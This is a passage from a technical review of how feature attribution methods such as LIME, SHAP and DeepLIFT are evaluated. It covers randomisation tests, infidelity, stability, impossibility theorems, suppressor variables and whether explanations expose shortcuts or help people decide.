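Many of the failing methods fail because they pass back only positive contributions. A backward pass multiplies the scores by one matrix per layer, and in these methods the matrices contain no negative numbers. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices maps every starting vector to almost the same direction.

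For example, suppose each layer turns the scores (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). After three layers, (1, 0) becomes (14, 13) and (0, 1) becomes (13, 14). The starting scores represent different classes, but the results are nearly the same. If each layer instead turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), the results after three layers are (2, 2) and (2, −2), which still point in different directions.

DeepLIFT separates positive and negative contributions at the nonlinear units, but its rule for weighted sums lets them mix. A negative weight turns a negative contribution to one layer into a positive contribution from the layer before. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed in the same way as the other methods, which supports their explanation.

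LIME and Kernel SHAP cannot fail for this reason, because they use the network's outputs and have no backward pass. Sixt and colleagues point out that these methods may still have other faults.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result of a randomisation test depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so the maps from a random network and a trained one may both highlight it. The two maps would then be similar even though the method works correctly.

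They therefore built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair by the photograph that came from a particular group of classes. A network reached about 0.77 accuracy on this task. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random network, so guided backpropagation now passed the test.

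This weakens the case for rejecting a method after one test on ordinary images. It doesn't refute Sixt and colleagues, who compared two classes using the same trained network. The findings are compatible if the early layers learned to filter out the irrelevant photograph, because a method that ignores the last layers could then still highlight the relevant one. Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods, and neither was LIME, DeepLIFT or SHAP.

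The code for Adebayo and colleagues' original experiment also had a bug, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed. The bug kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomized.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and takes the low similarity between maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The result doesn't justify that conclusion, because a method that calculated meaningless numbers from the weights would also give a different map for every network. Failing the test can therefore rule a method out, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method is faithful.

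### Models and data with known answers

A small formula can serve as a unit test, a programming term for a check of one case with a known result. One strict test uses the two-feature network and its equivalent with different wiring. A network that subtracts the second network's output from the first's outputs 0 for every input, so both features should score 0. The table adds two cases from earlier sections.

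| Test | Correct result | LIME | DeepLIFT with Rescale | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of the two equivalent networks at (3, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Output equals a column spread evenly from −10 to 10, input 1 | Not 0 | 0 with five bins | 1 | 1 |
| Model uses x₁ only, x₂ always equals x₁, score of x₂ at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 with marginal values, 0.25 with conditional ones |

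At least one version of each method fails one test. A completeness check would miss the DeepLIFT error, because −0.5 and 0.5 add up to the correct total of 0. RevealCancel passes the test that exposed this error, because it gives the two networks the same scores. The last row is a failure only if the user wants to know what the model uses rather than what the data contains.

Tests against a known rule work best when the correct score is zero or the model is linear. The rule identifies which features are relevant, but how much credit each one gets still depends on how credit is defined. For example, when a model outputs the minimum of two numbers, both numbers matter, but the formula does not determine whether they should share the credit equally.

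Larger tests use networks trained on artificial data. *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks* (Fluri, 2024) compared DeepLIFT, LIME, integrated gradients and two SHAP estimators on prediction tasks of varying difficulty. The methods did well when the features were nearly uncorrelated and much worse as the correlation grew. Adding irrelevant features made little difference. DeepLIFT had the best predictive power on most data sets, but Shapley sampling did better on the more complex ones.

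Older tests with known answers include the DNA simulation for DeepLIFT and the test of LIME on simple review classifiers, both described earlier. Each compared one method with weaker alternatives, so their results cannot be combined to rank the three methods. A network trained on artificial data, as in the DNA simulation, may also not have learned the rule that generated the labels, especially when correlated features let it make the same prediction in several ways.

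### Infidelity

Infidelity, which Yeh and co-authors proposed in 2019, measures how well the scores predict the effect of many different changes to the input. When each change removes some features, it is

infidelity = average of [ (sum of the removed features' scores) − (fall in the output) ]²

A perfect explanation has an infidelity of 0. Like the result of a deletion test, infidelity depends on which features the test removes. The table shows this for the two-feature network at (3, 1). Removing x₁ lowers the output by 1, removing x₂ raises it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 1.

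| Method | Scores | Infidelity, one feature removed | Infidelity, one or both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| LIME, width 0.6 | 1.20 and −0.80 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| SHAP, and DeepLIFT on the original network | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale on the second network | 2 and −1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The last column weights the three possible removals equally. With this weighting, the lowest possible infidelity is 0.11, for scores of 1.33 and −0.67, which none of the methods in the table produces. Anyone who accepted infidelity as the definition of faithfulness could directly calculate the scores that minimize it and would not need LIME, DeepLIFT or SHAP.

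Fluri also measured infidelity, along with sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. These are the averages over 100 repetitions on one of the artificial data sets:

| Method | Determination (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | **0.236** | 0.0040 | 7.5 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.223 | 0.0028 | 142 |
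| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.0035 | **2.8** |
| Expected gradients | 0.183 | 0.0037 | 21,809 |
| LIME | 0.107 | **0.0025** | 922 |

Determination is Fluri's measure of predictive power. DeepLIFT, LIME and integrated gradients also came first on a second data set, so each can rank best, depending on the measure.

The gap of 0.013 between the average determination scores of DeepLIFT and Shapley sampling may well be due to chance, given their standard deviations of 0.114 and 0.144. LIME's low infidelity is unsurprising, because LIME chooses its scores by minimising a similar squared error. But when Fluri moved from artificial data to an empirical application, DeepLIFT had lower infidelity than LIME.

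A few extreme values probably determine the average sensitivity for expected gradients, since the standard deviation was 41,842, almost twice the average. Expected gradients, Shapley sampling and LIME rely on random samples, so their scores can change between runs even when the input stays the same. The two methods with the lowest sensitivity, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, do not draw samples.

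Random sampling is also a problem for infidelity. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), who work on medical uses, object that estimating it takes many runs of the model and gives results that vary with the sample. They propose a replacement based on an older measure called Prediction Change. A replacement can remove this noise, but the 2024 rankings were also affected by how infidelity is defined, which a more exact calculation would not change.

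### Stability under small changes to the input

The newest head-to-head figures for all three methods concern stability. Vascotto and colleagues trained neural networks on five tables and compared the explanation of each test input with those of similar inputs. They created these neighbours in four steps:

1. Group the validation data into clusters and represent each cluster by one real row at its centre.
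2. For each test input, pick a central row from a nearby cluster.
3. Move the input's numbers about 5% of the way towards that row, and replace each category with the row's category with a probability of 5%.
4. Discard the altered input if the network now predicts a different class.

The stability score is the average rank correlation between the explanation of the original input and those of its neighbours.

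| Data set | Test inputs | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| HELOC | 500 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Cancer | 50 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 200 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

DeepLIFT was far more stable on every table. The direction agrees with older results. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reports that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME and SHAP considerably less robust than gradient maps. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024), Vascotto and co-authors left out LIME and SHAP because of their known instability. The 2025 figures are a brief check rather than a full benchmark, since they come from an appendix that justifies leaving out LIME and SHAP again.

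The SHAP figures are low, which is surprising because exact marginal values cannot change much if the network's output changes little. Sampling noise could explain part of the result, and running each method twice on the unchanged input would show how much.

Another possible cause is the use of ranks. For example, if a model returns the larger of two numbers and the reference is all zeros, the SHAP values are 0.51 and 0.50 at (1.01, 1), and 0.50 and 0.51 at (1, 1.01). Each value changes by only 0.01, but the rank correlation between the two explanations is −1. Even an exact method would therefore get low stability scores on inputs with many features of similar importance.

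The result also depends on how a researcher creates the neighbours. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025) compares the cluster method with random noise on a network that predicts frost. The stability of integrated gradients differed between the two methods, especially for the rarer class. The cluster method stays closer to the data than random noise, which can produce combinations of values that don't occur in real weather.

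A method that ignored the input would be perfectly stable without being faithful. A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly between nearby inputs. In the two-feature network, small changes to either feature around (1.9, 1) leave the output at 0. At (2.1, 1), the last ReLU is on and both features affect the output. An explanation of the network's response to small changes should therefore differ between these two points, but this difference would lower its score on a stability test.

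## What a user can infer from an attribution

Faithfulness tests evaluate a method in general, but a user usually has a particular question, and the same scores can be good evidence for answering one question and useless for another. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision. A data scientist may ask whether the model uses postcodes, a doctor whether a symptom causes the disease, and an auditor whether the model relies on something it should not.

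### Would the prediction change if the feature changed?

Consider two models with a single feature:

- Model A: f(x) = x
- Model B: f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 2)

| x | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| Model B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.9 | 2 |

In both models, the output at x = 3 is 3 higher than at the reference of 0. There is only one feature, so every method that satisfies completeness must give it a score of 3. But a small increase in x raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B, so a user who sees only the score cannot tell which way the output will move.

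*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem also arises with many features. The paper treats the user's question as a hypothesis test, in which the user looks at the scores and decides whether the model shows a certain behaviour. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct "yes" and specificity the chance of a correct "no", each in the worst case among the possible models. A user who ignores the scores and answers "yes" with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which sum to 1. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as neural networks are, no test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher sum. An attribution is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores.

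For SHAP and integrated gradients, this follows from linearity. Let f be any network, and let h be a function of one feature that is zero at the feature's reference and actual values but has a steep slope at the actual value. In the example, h is model B minus model A, which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 3 and has a slope of −2 at x = 3. Both methods give h a score of zero for every feature, so f and f + h get identical attributions, even if one output rises with the feature and the other falls. If the method uses a background set, h must average zero over the set's rows instead of being zero at a single reference value.

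The argument works only for a rich class of models, because f + h must also belong to the class. No such h exists among linear models, and a user who knows the reference can calculate each weight from the score.

SHAP with marginal values meets both conditions of the theorem. LIME does not, because its scores need not add up to the change in output, and the paper does not cover DeepLIFT. LIME and DeepLIFT can still miss the function h. If LIME replaces absent features with fixed values, it runs the network only where h is zero, so h does not affect its scores. LIME for tables draws many different values and might detect h, but only if the effects of h do not cancel. If h is a separate branch of the network, DeepLIFT gives that branch a total score of zero.

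The theorem is about what a user can conclude from the scores of a method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Later papers often misstate it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes it as a proof that no method can have both properties, although SHAP and integrated gradients do. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

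It is also a worst-case result. Trained networks may rarely contain functions like h, in which case the scores may predict the effect of small changes quite well. But a user can't tell from the scores alone whether this is so.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that once the question is precise, a user can answer it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. One run at x = 3.1 is enough to distinguish models A and B, but more complicated questions take more runs. If 5% of the inputs in some neighbourhood would change a decision, 20 random runs miss all of them 36% of the time, and 100 runs only 0.6% of the time. Testing could still miss a behaviour confined to a tiny part of the neighbourhood. Direct testing is a practical alternative for anyone who can run the model, so the criticism in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) that the theorem offers no clear way forward seems unfair.

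Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove a further limit on recourse, which is advice on how to obtain a different decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot Be Robust* shows that in general no single attribution method can always point towards a change that helps and also change only slightly when the input does. Suppose a model accepts values of x that are at most −1 or at least 1, and an applicant can change x by no more than 1. Someone at 0.1 has to increase x, and someone at −0.1 has to decrease it. A score that changes smoothly between them must pass through zero, where it points in neither direction. The paper gives counterexamples for LIME and SHAP. Returning several attributions can avoid the problem, and here would show an applicant at 0 that either direction works.

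### How much an explanation rules out

Someone who knows a model's prediction for one input can rule out every model that would have predicted something else. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether the explanation lets that person rule out any more models.

They compare two sets of functions. The first contains all functions of a known class, such as decision trees, that give the same prediction at the input. The second contains only those that also have the same explanation there. An explanation is *non-trivial* if the second set is smaller. It is *informative* if the second set is also less complex, as measured by its Rademacher complexity:

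R_n(explain) < R_n(predict)

To find this complexity, one draws n random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, measures how closely the best function in the set can match the labels, and averages the result over many draws. A set that can match any labels contains functions with almost any behaviour, so a user learns very little about the model from knowing that it belongs to the set.

If a model is a linear function of one feature, its prediction at one input narrows it down to the lines through that point. The gradient then identifies which line it is. But if the function may also have tiny, steep wiggles around the line, the gradient at that point might reflect only the slope of a wiggle. Knowing the gradient still rules out some functions, but those that remain can fit random labels as well as the full set could.

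SHAP looks at a much larger part of the input space, so one might expect it to do better. With d features, however, it provides d equations for 2^d − 1 unknown averages, which means 10 equations for 1,023 unknowns when there are ten features. Günther and colleagues prove two results about SHAP with marginal values and decision trees:

- If the trees can have any depth and the data has a density (so no single input has positive probability), SHAP is not informative for any tree, input or number of sample points.
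- If the depth has a fixed limit and the density is positive everywhere, SHAP is informative once the number of sample points is large enough.

The proof of the first result uses the fact that the SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep tree can fit random labels at other points, using boxes small enough to contain none of those inputs. The labels can then take any values without changing the explanation.

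The same holds for sums of separate functions, g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …, if each function can be a tree of any depth. SHAP is exact for such models, since the score of feature j is gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ. But a user can infer nothing about a house of 101 square metres from a correct score for one of 100 square metres if the function can jump anywhere in between.

Explanations can become informative when the user has more information about the model or the explanation itself. Gradients are informative if the developer can guarantee that the model's slope is limited and changes slowly. With only a limit on the slope, they are informative if the developer also certifies how little the explanation varies within a given distance of the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations without such guarantees are meaningless for audits. They also doubt that such explanations would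 be appropriate under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns explanations of individual decisions.

"Meaningless" seems too strong, because completeness still lets a user work out a deep tree's average prediction from its SHAP values. That average is a fact about the model, though it doesn't reduce the Rademacher complexity. The SHAP results are also about trees, not neural networks, and the paper treats LIME as an approximate gradient, which does not fit LIME's default settings for tabular data. The narrower practical lesson is that a single explanation does not show how the model treats other inputs, even nearby ones.

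### Does the model use the feature?

A nonzero score can be much stronger evidence than a zero about whether the model uses a feature. An exact marginal SHAP value is always zero for a feature that the model ignores, so a nonzero value proves that the model uses the feature. Conditional SHAP values do not support this conclusion, and neither do DeepLIFT scores, which can be nonzero even when the output never changes. With estimates from Kernel SHAP or LIME, a user also needs to check that the score is larger than the sampling noise.

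With any of the three methods, a feature can score zero even though the model uses it. The feature may equal its reference value, or its effects may cancel, as they did for the woman's gender in the admissions model. Such a coincidence is less likely if the feature scores zero on many inputs. Testing the model directly is again simpler. If two inputs differ only in one feature and the outputs differ, the model uses that feature.

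Even that test does not settle whether a model is fair, because a model that does not use ethnicity can still treat ethnic groups differently by using postcodes. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that explanations calculated after training cannot certify fair treatment, because what counts as fair depends on causal assumptions that data alone cannot supply. They also point out that a model can give two groups the same decisions for different reasons. Attributions may help an auditor notice such a difference, but finding none does not prove that the model is fair.

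A feature can also have a nonzero SHAP value without helping to guarantee the prediction, as an earlier example showed. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends this criticism to regression models, so the problem does not come from turning class labels into numbers.

### Features with no relation to the outcome

A model may have good reason to use a feature that carries no information about the outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple case. The outcome z is −1 or 1, and the model receives two measurements:

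x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η

where η is random noise. One can think of x₁ as a microphone that records a signal plus background noise, and x₂ as a second microphone that records only the noise. The second microphone alone is useless for predicting z. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so a model with weights of 1 and −1 is always right. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the sign of x₁ alone gives the correct answer only 84% of the time. A feature like x₂, which is unrelated to the outcome but helps to remove noise from another feature, is called a suppressor variable.

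The model is linear and both features average zero. With zero as the reference, DeepLIFT, SHAP and a LIME regression without a penalty therefore all give x₁ its own value as a score, and x₂ minus its value. The table shows these scores for two inputs with the outcome z = 1, next to conditional SHAP values for noise with a standard deviation of 1:

| Noise | Input | LIME, DeepLIFT and marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
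|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (3, 2) | 3 and −2 | 0.998 and 0.002 |
| −0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.73 and 0.27 |

In the second row, the useless microphone gets as much credit as the one that recorded the signal. Conditional values reduce its share but do not remove it. When x₁ is 0.5, the outcome is still uncertain, and learning the noise resolves it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains this as collider bias, which arises when two independent causes have a common effect. The signal and the noise are independent, but once x₁ is known, learning about one also tells you about the other.

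The score for x₂ correctly describes the model, which uses x₂ and would predict less well without it. The score is misleading only if the user takes it to mean that x₂ is related to z. Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. Many popular methods fail by that definition. The deletion test fails too, because it counts x₂ as important when deleting it makes the predictions worse.

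Haufe and co-authors (2014) corrected the weights of linear models by replacing each one with the covariance between its feature and the model's output. In the microphone example, this gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) applies a similar correction to the local linear models from LIME or Kernel SHAP, and reports fewer false positives on a benchmark of artificial images. The corrected scores suit a scientist looking for the signal, but they would mislead an engineer deciding which microphone can be switched off, because they give zero to one that the model needs.

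*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that LIME, SHAP and several other methods all assigned importance to suppressor variables in a simulation. It also says that the effect of suppressors on real explanations is hard to estimate and may vary widely between fields.

Even if a feature is associated with the outcome, it may not cause it. As Janzing and colleagues note, the outcome may instead cause the feature. For example, flu causes fever, so an attribution method can correctly give fever a high score in a model that predicts flu. But lowering the patient's temperature would lower the prediction without curing the flu.

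### Is the model relying on something it should not?

The best-known successes of attribution methods are discoveries of shortcuts, such as the header words in the newsgroup messages and the snow behind the wolves. In 2019, Lapuschkin and co-authors reported that layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was much more common in one class than in the other, so the classifier could use it instead of the animal.

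Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a highlighted watermark is good evidence of a shortcut. They trained networks on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. The first version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture above a random cat picture, was 0.92 on similar test pictures but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

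The researchers then used five methods, including expected gradients (under the name Gradient SHAP) but not LIME or DeepLIFT, to explain the networks' predictions for pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average size of the scores in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. In all three groups of networks, this ratio was much higher for pictures with a watermark. The watermark's presence accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network had learned from class-dependent watermarks accounted for at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector.

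A user who saw the watermark highlighted would therefore have suspected a shortcut in every network, including those trained without watermarks. Some of this attribution may be correct, because an unfamiliar watermark can also affect a prediction. For the networks trained without watermarks, the AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.85 on pictures with the 80/20 pattern. But for those trained with watermarks on half of each class, it was about 0.89 on all three test sets, and the watermark was still highlighted. The study also used only the absolute values of the scores, and their signs might have helped to distinguish the networks.

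Lapuschkin and co-authors may still have been right about their classifier, but the result shows that the heat map alone could not have proved it. They got stronger evidence by editing the pictures. Removing the watermark from a horse picture or adding it to a car picture could change the predicted class.

Medical researchers have also combined maps with further tests. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used expected gradients, among other techniques, on networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The maps often highlighted text markers and image edges, outside the lungs. The networks also did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, as one would expect if they had learned features of particular data sources.

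In each of these successes, the flaw was visible, it occupied its own part of the input, and a person could recognise it as irrelevant. Adebayo and co-authors examined harder cases in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted false signals in training images and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals with no clear location, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a planted signal when the model did not rely on it, which agrees with the watermark study.

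### Do explanations help people predict or decide?

A user who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help with this by having 32 trained participants predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. The test inputs came without explanations, because an explanation can give away the answer. In a second task, participants saw an input with its explanation and predicted the output after a change to that input. The study covered five methods, including LIME but not SHAP or DeepLIFT. LIME clearly improved participants' predictions for tabular data but not for text. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, so a user's belief that an explanation helps is poor evidence that it does.

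Finding a faulty model seems harder. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and co-authors asked people to judge whether image classifiers were ready for use. The participants failed to identify defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on whether the predicted labels were correct.

An explanation improves decisions if people who see it with a model's prediction decide better than people who see only the prediction. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared these groups on three data sets, with a model about as accurate as the participants. Working with the model improved participants' decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the model's recommendation, whether or not it was right. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and co-authors also found no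 significant benefit from adding explanations to a model's predictions. These results cover many kinds of explanation, so LIME or SHAP could still help in a particular task, but anyone who claims that they do should measure the benefit.

### Questions that match what the scores measure

SHAP values suit a user who wants to divide up a total, like the bank in the earlier example that had to trace the effect of another company's credit score. The shares do not predict the effect of a small change, but this user does not need them to.

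Scores also help users decide what to test. A network for DNA sequences may have hundreds of input positions, too many to try every combination of changes. If DeepLIFT highlights the same short pattern in many sequences, a biologist can alter that pattern in the network's input and then in the laboratory. A false lead wastes one experiment, whereas the same mistake in an audit could lead someone to wrongly reject or approve a model. Attributions can also miss patterns, so a search guided by them is not complete.

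A user can learn more from many explanations than from one. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, and the background set stays the same, each marginal SHAP value is a point on one feature's curve, shifted by a constant. The scores for 1,000 houses of different sizes would then show how the predicted price changes with area. If two houses with the same area get different scores for area, the model must combine area with another feature. The analyst can then vary area together with other features in later runs.
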